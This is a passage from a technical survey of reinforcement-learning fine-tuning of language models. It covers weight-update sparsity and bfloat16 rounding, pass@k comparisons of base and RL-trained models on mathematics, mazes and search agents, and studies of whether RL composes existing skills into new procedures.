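Update sparsity is the share of a model's weights that training leaves unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured it mainly in publicly released models, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Across seven algorithms and ten models, RL changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL straight after pretraining, kept 86% of its weights unchanged. The researchers used the term RL broadly, since four of their seven algorithms, including DPO, learn from fixed datasets of better and worse responses.

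The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, but the normalisation layers hardly changed. Runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the new model did as well as the fully trained one or better.

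They concluded that sparsity comes mainly from training on data close to what the policy would produce. A KL penalty made almost no difference, since 69.8% of weights were unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. Rejection fine-tuning left 91% unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left less than 8% unchanged.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remeasured sparsity with a stricter test that counts any change in a weight's stored value. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The lowest unchanged shares after RL came from long runs on varied tasks, which changed more than 60% of the weights.

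Measured sparsity depends heavily on the test used to decide whether a weight has changed. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, Zhu and colleagues found 54% of weights unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 77% using the fixed 0.00001 tolerance, which misses real changes in very small weights. *Sparsity Curse* also reports an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with 47% unchanged, so sparsity doesn't cleanly separate the two methods.

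### How rounding hides a change

Large training systems usually keep two copies of the weights. The optimiser updates a master copy in float32. The system then rounds these weights to bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, and uses the rounded copy to generate rollouts and compute gradients. Most of the studies above compared bfloat16 weights.

Bfloat16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps widen as weights get larger. Rounding to the nearest value hides any change smaller than half a gap, which is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size.

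Take a weight of 0.02:

1. It lies between 1/64 (0.015625) and 1/32 (0.03125), where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.015625/128, or about 0.000122, apart.
2. If the master copy starts exactly on one of these values, it must move half that distance, about 0.000061, before the rounded copy changes.
3. At one millionth per step, always in the same direction, this takes about 61 steps.

For roughly the first 60 steps, a comparison of the rounded copies would show no change. The master copy changes at every step, because neighbouring float32 values near 0.02 are only about two billionths apart.

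These numbers are typical of RL. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its median weight had a magnitude of 0.025, and each update changed a weight by roughly 0.000001. After four updates, 98.8% of the rounded weights still had their original values.

The size of each step depends mostly on the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can move by about the learning rate. Developers generally use lower learning rates for RL than for SFT, because large updates make RL unstable. With a learning rate ten times as high, our weight would show a change after about six steps. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. Differences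 in sparsity between released RL and SFT models may therefore be partly due to their learning rates.

### One update versus a whole run

Papers report sparsity both for a single update and for a whole run, and the figures aren't interchangeable. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although about 99% of gradients were non-zero. Per-step sparsity stayed above 98.5% even when the rollouts came from a policy up to 31 steps old, so it doesn't require perfectly fresh samples.

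| Weights compared | Unchanged in bfloat16 | Unchanged in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after one RL update | About 99% | About 0.5% |
| Before and after a whole RL run | 36% to 92% | Almost none |

If each step changed a random 1% of weights, fewer than 2% would be unchanged after 400 steps. Actual runs leave far more weights unchanged because the same ones keep changing. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that by the tenth update of a 30-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier update. Small weights, and those whose master value lies close to a rounding boundary, are the easiest to change repeatedly.

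Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the float32 master copy accumulates small updates and should eventually cross a boundary. This objection is fair for long runs, since our weight would have crossed many boundaries after 3,000 steps in one direction. But training may push a weight up on one batch and down on the next. If each step's direction were random, the weight would typically need about 61², or 3,700, steps to drift far enough to show a change. Sparsity over a whole run therefore requires both coarse rounding and updates that are very small or tend to cancel out.

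Near-policy data could contribute to sparse updates if it pushes weights in a less consistent direction than demonstrations do. In one run, Mukherjee and colleagues found that another 8% of weights had moved and then returned to their starting values.

### Training at higher precision

Sparsity does not seem essential to how RL works. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, the updates were not sparse, but the models performed identically.

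Hu and colleagues measured the same kind of update in four formats:

| Number format | Weights unchanged after one update |
|---|---|
| Float32 | 0.54% |
| Float16 | 97.6% |
| Bfloat16 | 99.4% |
| FP8 (an 8-bit format) | 99.9% |

Float16 has as many bits as bfloat16 but uses more of them for precision, so it shows about four times as many changes. The model and training method are the same throughout, so the differences come from the format.

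Updates hidden by bfloat16 rounding can have a large effect on behaviour. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. After one optimiser step, the float32 version went from solving 17% of them to 84%, while the bfloat16 version stayed at 19% for three steps. With so few puzzles the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be chance. In full runs with a less biased rounding method, a comparable gain took roughly 10 to 20 steps, so the one-step result may be unusually fast.

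The average weight moved by no more than about a millionth in that step, yet most of the answers changed. A single step is unlikely to have built a puzzle-solving procedure from nothing. It more likely made the model use abilities it already had, which would fit the weak version of the reweighting claim. But the experiment shows that we can't infer a small change in behaviour from a small change in the weights.

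Gao and Gao estimate that the policy generating the rollouts lags 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser, a range that includes our 61-step example. The mismatch controls described earlier don't detect this lag, because both of the programs they compare use the rounded weights.

Rounding can therefore slow learning, but its effect on final accuracy varies. Nazemi and colleagues found that each extra bit of precision sped up learning, but that ordinary bfloat16 training usually caught up on competition mathematics. On another kind of logic puzzle, Gao and Gao saw accuracy under ordinary rounding peak at 57% and then drop to 33%. With their alternative, final accuracy averaged 57%, although one of the four runs also fell sharply.

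### Does RL avoid certain directions?

Zhu and colleagues treat sparsity as a visible sign of a deeper tendency, and explain it in three parts:

1. Each on-policy update changes the policy only a little in KL, even without an explicit penalty.
2. The structure of the pretrained network steers these small updates away from its most influential directions.
3. Bfloat16 hides the smallest of the remaining changes.

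The second part of the claim is new and concerns which weights RL changes. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and the strongest are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest patterns and called the largest entries in the result principal weights. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict and small weights more often. The principal directions barely rotated under RL but rotated substantially under SFT.

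Bfloat16 rounding is more likely to hide a change in a large weight than in a small one. Principal weights are often large, so RL would seem to avoid them even if it moved every weight equally. We would also expect the limited rotation from any small update, whatever its direction, because Zhu and colleagues prove that an update's size limits how far it can rotate the principal directions.

They also ran two experiments that intervene in training. In the first, training only about 70% of the weights, chosen to be small or non-principal, closely reproduced full RL, while training only the principal half worked worst. In the second, they rewrote some layers in different coordinates without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the weights that RL changed then overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only as much as chance predicts. These results are better evidence that the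 network's structure affects where updates appear. But rewriting a layer also changes which of its weights are small, and updates to large weights take longer to reach the rounded copy, so rounding could account for part of both results.

In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives it feedback on every token. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, found that the weight updates from this method were also small and sparse and tended to fall outside the principal weights. This suggests that the pattern doesn't come from having only one reward per response.

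The overlap between runs is weaker evidence of a special RL subnetwork than it seems, since the same small weights are the easiest to change in any run. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of independently trained RL models and found them nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. So runs may change many of the same weights, but in unrelated directions. Averaging two of these models made them worse at school mathematics, while averaging two SFT models improved performance.

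Mukherjee and colleagues also found that RL's updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Rank is the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce an update exactly. It counts a barely detectable pattern the same as a dominant one, so a high rank doesn't show that RL makes broad use of each matrix. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that a common way of counting rank gives 97% for several fine-tuning updates and 99.6% for random noise.

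Stable rank is more informative. It is the sum of the squared strengths of all the patterns, divided by the square of the largest strength. An update with one pattern of strength 10 and 999 of strength 0.1 has a rank of 1,000 but a stable rank of only 1.1. By this measure, the updates in the noise-baseline study were at least 4.5 times more concentrated than noise. Those updates came from SFT and similar training, not on-policy RL, but Yu and colleagues found the same combination of nearly full rank and concentrated strength in on-policy distillation.

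### What a count of changed weights can show

Changing only a few weights can still change a model's behaviour a lot. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) chose weights before training by how strongly the model's output probabilities responded to small changes in them. They then used RL to train only those weights in a 1.7-billion-parameter pretrained model. Training 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of full training's improvement in mathematics, and training 5% produced 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

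That 0.1% is still about 1.7 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 3.4 megabytes, far more than the 500-line training script that the commenter in the first section used to estimate the size of a learning algorithm. A sparse update is therefore large enough to encode a new procedure. A later section discusses whether RL can find one.

Changing many weights doesn't necessarily change behaviour, either. Zhu and colleagues rewrote layers in different coordinates, which altered many weights without affecting the model's outputs. Far more weights changed in Shenfeld's float32 models than in the bfloat16 ones, but both performed the same, so sparsity is also a poor explanation for RL's low forgetting.

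RL's updates are small at the usual learning rates, and they may favour some directions over others. That would make it easier for RL to adjust existing mechanisms than to rebuild the network. But a count of changed weights, like scores on other tasks, can't show whether RL has built a new procedure from existing parts or made an old one run more often.

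## Does RL solve problems that the base model cannot?

RL-trained models usually solve more problems than their base models in a single attempt. In most published comparisons, though, the base model solves more when both get hundreds of attempts per problem, which suggests that RL mainly makes existing solutions more frequent. In one of the exceptions, a base model solved none of a set of five-step mazes in 1,024 attempts each, but its RL-trained version solved them all within 128.

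### How the comparison works

Researchers give the base model and the RL-trained model the same problems and measure pass@k as *k* grows. If RL only made existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with enough attempts, but if RL made new solutions possible, the trained model should stay ahead.

The base model can also overtake. Take an invented benchmark of two problems:

| Model | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
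|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| RL-trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

RL has made this model 30 times as accurate on average, but a hundred times less likely to solve problem 2 on any one attempt. That loss barely affects the average success rate at one attempt, and the gain on problem 1 barely affects the average at 256 attempts.

### Where the base models caught up

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared purely pretrained models with versions that another group had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correctness. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B on benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. The RL-trained models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, at values of *k* in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32B base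 model led by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128. The pattern was the same in coding and visual reasoning, where the starting models were already fine-tuned.

RL increased the number of Minerva problems that the seven-billion-parameter model solved nearly every time, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the RL-trained model could.

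Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in a text. Under the base model, the RL-trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the most typical of the base model's own answers. This is weak evidence that the base model could already produce the reasoning, because the test used only two problems and perplexity averages over tokens. In a thousand-token answer, ten decisive tokens with a probability of 1% each under the base model would raise the perplexity by only about 5%.

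Changing the training recipe made little difference. With six RL algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RL was far from making the model reliably solve every problem that the base model can solve in 256 samples. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly at large *k*. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, which is further evidence that a reverse-KL penalty doesn't preserve coverage.

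Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. Pass@k can therefore detect when training lets a model solve problems that the base model cannot.

### Counting gains and losses

A model's average score can stay the same even when the set of problems it can solve changes. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore counted how many problems each model solved at least once. They gave the larger set of models 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of most other problems. They tested OLMo 2 only on mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

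| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Only after RL | Only before RL | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the problems RL improved are among the much larger number in the "both" column. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL was right on 96% of single attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

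On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%.

Fine-tuning doesn't always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or the RL algorithm DAPO. The SFT model could solve at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model could solve fewer on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of problems in one attempt, compared with 36% for the SFT model, but with 256 attempts it solved 55%, compared with 67%.

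### Impossible, not found and rare

The question in this section's title has different answers depending on what "cannot" means:

- **Impossible** means that every correct response has a probability of exactly zero, which happens only when the sampler discards unlikely tokens.
- **Not found within budget** means that a certain number of attempts produced no success. This is all that a pass@k test can observe.
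- **Rare** means that the success rate is low but above zero.

When a base model fails every attempt at a problem, the number of attempts limits how high its success rate could plausibly be. The 95% upper confidence limit is 4.6% after 64 failures, 1.2% after 256, 0.29% after 1,024, and 0.04% after 8,192. Even at a success rate of 0.04%, GRPO might sample correct responses many times over a long run on many similar problems. A base model's failure in 8,192 attempts therefore doesn't show that RL created the solution from nothing.

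*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling and search. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour inside that set more reliable, and creates one if it enlarges the set. By this definition, it is possible for SFT to create a capability and for RL to merely elicit one. The paper also distinguishes rare behaviours, which the model produces in full if sampled enough, from behaviours behind a barrier, which require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps.

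The definition is useful because it requires people to state a sampling budget, but it also makes creation a matter of degree. If a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of 1%, it completes all four about once in 100 million attempts. A thousand samples would almost certainly contain no complete solution, while a billion would contain about ten on average. Training could reach the solution differently, because partial credit or easier problems can make each step more common in turn.

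AI systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026, so they aren't confined to mathematics that people have already written. To learn how much of that ability came from RL, we would need to test the pre-RL models on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts.

### Lucky answers and discarded tokens

Guessing is more likely to succeed when *k* is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model that writes varied but bad reasoning could therefore gain more from extra attempts than an RL-trained model that repeats one wrong answer.

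Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, after excluding an ambiguous case, and the RL-trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses don't account for most of the base model's successes in these samples, though the AIME check is tiny. The coding results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up with the RL-trained models there too.

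The objection applies more strongly to some of the puzzles in *The Invisible Leash?*. ProRL fell behind on leg-counting puzzles, where the answer is a single number, and on puzzles about family relationships, where the answer is a word such as "aunt". A model that guesses widely would eventually get many of these right, so part of the reported loss may be lost lucky guesses.

The sampling settings can also make RL seem to remove more solutions than it does. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose RL has raised one token to 90% and left its only rival at 10%. The temperature is usually applied first, changing these to 97.5% and 2.5%, and the cut-off then removes the rival. A solution that depends on the rival token will never appear, however large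 *k* is, even though the model itself still gives it a reasonable probability.

The RL-trained model still had a lower pass@k than the base model after its sampling temperature was raised to make its outputs equally varied. The higher temperature improved its pass@k only a little, so sampling temperature explains at most part of the gap.

### Can overtraining hide real gains?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it can narrow the policy and make other problems unsolvable. GRPO gets its signal only from groups that contain a success, so nearly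 all its updates come from problems whose pass@256 is already close to 1.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16% of the training weight to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

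Chen and colleagues then tracked 265 held-out problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of them at least once. By the end of training it solved only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could.

Some of these changes are noise. If training doesn't change a problem's success rate, and the problem is solved only once across 256 attempts before training and 256 after, that success is equally likely to fall in either set. Five successes would all fall in the later set only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 gains, three had at least five correct answers after training, and one of those had at least ten. Of the 152 losses, 32 had at least five correct answers before training. The test gives solid evidence that RL removed solutions but only slight evidence that it added any, though the problem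 with at least ten successes is hard to attribute to chance.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the proposed cause. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would get no signal from groups of rollouts that all fail, but their method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including any right answers the model has yet to sample.

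The starting model could probably already solve many of those problems. A model with a pass@256 of 99% on a problem still fails eight attempts in a row 87% of the time. The method that Chen and colleagues eventually recommend gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. A model trained this way had a pass@256 within half a point of the starting model's on three benchmarks and ten points (three problems) higher on the 2025 AIME. The method seems to do more to prevent losses than to help the model solve new problems.

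### Does longer training widen reach again?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that RL first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. For example, a solution might have three possible next steps: a bad one that never leads to the right answer, a familiar one that does so 80% of the time, and a rare one that always does. While the bad step is common, the average reward is low, and both of the other steps earn more than the average. RL makes both more likely, but the familiar step gains probability much faster because the policy takes it more often.

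When the bad step has almost disappeared and the rare step has a probability of 1%, the average reward is 80.2%. The familiar step's reward is now slightly below average, so each update moves probability from it to the rare step.

Policy gradient recovers the rare step only if it is better than the familiar one, rather than equally good. Even then, recovery may take impractically long, as in the worst case of coverage collapse described earlier.

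Most runs in which coverage was measured over time show the opposite order. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the number of newly solved problems peaked early, and problems the model could no longer solve accumulated afterwards. Wu and colleagues saw coverage of Minerva and the 2025 AIME rise partway through training, then end below its starting level. These runs may have been too short to reach the second stage, but there was no sign of it in their results.

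NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* tested a much longer schedule, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. The model could have made all of these gains by becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve, but rarely did.

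ProRL belongs to the same series of models, so the counts by Wu and colleagues help answer that. Version 2 solved 48 problems that its starting model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics. An earlier version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts shown on three puzzle tasks: transforming a row of cells, planning how to move boxes and colouring a 20-point graph. Long training on varied tasks can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve in some areas. But it didn't prevent the 175 losses, and version 2 had more gains and more losses than the earlier version.

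### Mazes that the base model never solved

Mathematics and coding fill a large part of a language model's pretraining text, so a base model may already solve most benchmark problems, at least on rare attempts. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, looked for a task that the base model couldn't solve even rarely. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model that reads images and text, a picture of a maze and asked for a list of moves. They trained the model with GRPO on 4,700 mazes with paths of up to five steps, then tested it on paths of up to ten.

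| Steps in the maze | Before RL, pass@1 | After RL, pass@1 | Before RL, pass@1024 | After RL, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 61.1% | 69% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 17% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 14% |
| 8 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This reverses the usual pattern. On five-step mazes, the starting model's curve stayed at zero at *k* = 512 and *k* = 1,024. The six- and seven-step results are more interesting because those mazes were longer than any in training.

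Shen and colleagues conclude that RL induced new behaviour. But the starting model solved none of the five-step mazes, which is worse than chance. There are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible lists of five moves, so a program that picked lists at random would solve 63% of these mazes within 1,024 attempts. The model's failure therefore doesn't mean that solutions were extremely hard to find. Something, perhaps a habit of writing shorter lists, kept the model from producing them. RL may have removed that obstacle as well as teaching the model to navigate the mazes.

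The gains on longer mazes are harder to explain that way. Random lists of six moves would solve 22% of the six-step mazes in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved 41%. Its successes were also more concentrated on particular mazes than those of random guessing would be. Doubling the attempts from 512 to 1,024 raised the share of solved mazes only from 40.8% to 41%, so the model solved some mazes about 1% of the time and the rest hardly ever. It must have used information from the picture, at least on the mazes it could solve.

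This result fits the limits of on-policy sampling described earlier. Rewarding only complete solutions would at first have given the model nothing to learn from on five-step mazes. Shen and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct move at the start of a list, and they included one- and two-step mazes that the model could sometimes solve. NVIDIA also used rewards with intermediate values for its logic puzzles. In both of the clearest positive cases, then, the model could earn some reward before it first solved a problem completely.

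RL training on mazes also helped with real maps. On walking-trail maps, it improved the average route score from 2.29 to 1.47, where 1 is the shortest possible route, while SFT on the same mazes reached 1.90. This suggests that the model learned something that applies beyond maze drawings, but an improved average doesn't show whether the model can now solve any map problems that it couldn't before.

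### Agents that can search

An agent takes actions, such as running a search, and sees the results before it answers. This gives the base model another way to fail. If the agent must first find out who directed a film, it can't answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" with a single search, even if it repeats that search many times. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most *T* rounds of interaction.

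The experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model, with two copies trained on the same 200 search questions, one with GRPO and the other with SFT. The SFT copy learned from demonstrations built from the correct source paragraphs. Each model had 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five rounds of searching on questions that allowed it. Each search covered ten paragraphs, two of which contained the needed facts.

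| Type of problem (100 of each) | Solved before training | Solved after SFT | Solved after RL | Gained and lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | +3, −3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | +5, −1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | +5, −1 |

On the dependent searches, RL slightly lowered the agent's success rate with one attempt, from 36.3% to 33.5%, but raised it with about four or more. Zhai and colleagues present this as evidence that RL expands what an agent can do. On mathematics benchmarks, RL usually has the opposite effect, improving results with one attempt and worsening them with many.

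The evidence for that is weak. If RL had made no difference, each of the six questions solved by only one model would have been equally likely to be solved by either, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time (exact sign test). Failing 64 attempts is also weak evidence that a model cannot solve a question, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would fail all 64 more than half the time.

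The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL-trained model solved nine of the dependent-search questions that the SFT model didn't, and the SFT model solved one that the RL-trained model didn't. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This supports the claim that RL preserved more of the agent's ability to solve these questions than SFT did, at least with these demonstrations and one training run of each kind. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches, the RL-trained model 46, and the SFT model only 15.

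Zhai and colleagues themselves conclude that RL reweighted strategies the starting model already had, particularly favouring those that made better use of search results. Both the starting model and the RL-trained one stopped benefiting from extra interaction after two rounds, so RL didn't teach longer chains of searches. The starting model also predicted the RL-trained model's search queries well, and its reasoning about the results somewhat less well.

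"RL expanded what the agent could do" and "RL reweighted existing strategies" can describe the same result. An agent that can already search and extract a name may rarely do both in the right order. If RL makes that order common, the agent could solve new questions within a fixed sampling budget. Researchers can't tell from public benchmark questions which of these skills the model had before RL, so some build tasks from skills they have taught the model themselves.

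## Can RL combine old skills into new procedures?

RL can teach a model a long procedure that it almost never completes, if training includes shorter problems that use the same steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so only about one group of eight rollouts in 21,000 would contain a success. But it solves two-step problems 9% of the time, so more than half of the groups of eight rollouts on them would contain a success. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve ten-step problems about 35% of the time without having trained on any ten-step problems.

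This avoids the exponential barrier that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved for outcome rewards, because the model never has to find a ten-step solution by luck. But it requires easier problems with checkable answers, and it assumes that a step learned in a short problem works equally well in a long one. It also assumes that a model that can perform each step can chain them together, although it might fail to pass the result of one step to the next. To test these assumptions, several groups have taught models the individual steps, so that they know what each model could do before RL.

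### A grammar in which every step can be checked

The most controlled of these studies is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), which uses an invented grammar with 20 letters. Each rule expands a letter into a short string or, in reverse, contracts the string back into the letter. In one example, c expands to ae and a expands to bc, so the word bae contracts to bc and then to a.

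The researchers pretrained a small Transformer (the standard language-model architecture) from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions. Each step in a chain applied exactly one rule.

In the RL task, the model had to contract a long word back into the single letter it had been expanded from. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format, each step started from the previous result, and the final letter was correct. The reward didn't depend on whether the steps followed the grammar.

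The model could write at most 256 tokens. In the easiest of five groups of problems, the shortest solution that applies one rule at a time fits within that limit. Each harder group needs one more step than the group before, so the model can solve the harder problems only by taking shortcuts. RL training used the three easiest groups.

The pretrained model made 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems in each of five difficulty groups. It solved ten problems in the easiest group, three in the second, one in the third and none in the two hardest. It failed all 32,768 attempts in those two groups, so its average success rate on them was very probably below 0.01%. After RL, the model could solve problems in both groups within 16 attempts.

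Because the grammar is known, a program could classify every step the model wrote. Some valid shortcuts combined successive contractions, such as going directly from bae to a. Others performed two independent contractions in parallel. Early in RL, most successful solutions used single rules. Combined contractions began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single rules by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions became common later. By the end, the model had already used most of its combined contractions at earlier checkpoints, so it wasn't finding new ones by chance each time.

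Some groups of problems also prepared the model for others, because rewards on problems that need one shortcut can make the model use shortcuts often enough to solve problems that need several.

These results are consistent with the rule that on-policy RL reinforces only what the policy samples. During training, the researchers sampled from only the five most likely tokens at each step, so the shortcuts that RL reinforced came from continuations the policy already ranked highly. A shortcut is only a few tokens long, so the policy is much more likely to sample one by chance than a complete solution to a hard problem.

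### Why imitating successes stalls

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained models with rejection fine-tuning, using the same prompts, reward, group size and KL penalty. These models improved faster at first and then levelled off, while the GRPO models kept improving. The final gap was largest on the hardest problems.

After rejection fine-tuning, the model attempted many shortcuts, but most broke the rules of the grammar. When an invalid step still leads to the correct final letter, rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole output, including that step. GRPO also trains on the failed outputs and makes steps that are common in them less likely.

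We can calculate this effect for any feature of an output. Suppose *n* of the *G* rollouts in a group succeed, and the feature appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures. Ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and differences between tokens, GRPO changes the feature's probability in the direction of

*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)

In a group with two successes and two failures, an invalid step that appears in one success and both failures scores 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes it less likely. A valid shortcut that appears in one success and no failures scores +0.5. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces the step and the shortcut equally because each appears in half of the successes.

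The difference between rejection fine-tuning and policy gradient comes from small samples. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods move the model in the same direction, as in Shenfeld's proof. Larger groups and more frequent sampling might therefore narrow the gap.

### Pretraining as a supply of parts

The shortcuts depended on how the pretraining text arranged the contractions. The program that generated this text gave contractions extra weight. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gave the contraction a 25% chance, while the usual weight of 4 gave it 57%. A higher weight made contractions more frequent and more likely to follow one another.

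Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed shortcuts during RL. To test whether the frequency of contractions was the reason, the researchers created another pretraining set with as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but fewer in a row. The resulting model did about as poorly as one pretrained with a weight of 1. The benefit of a higher weight therefore came from consecutive contractions, which RL could then compress into single steps.

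Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar test with arithmetic word problems. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and counted a solution as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. RL didn't raise pass@128 on problems of this size, which the base model could nearly always solve within 128 attempts. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too far beyond the pretraining range.

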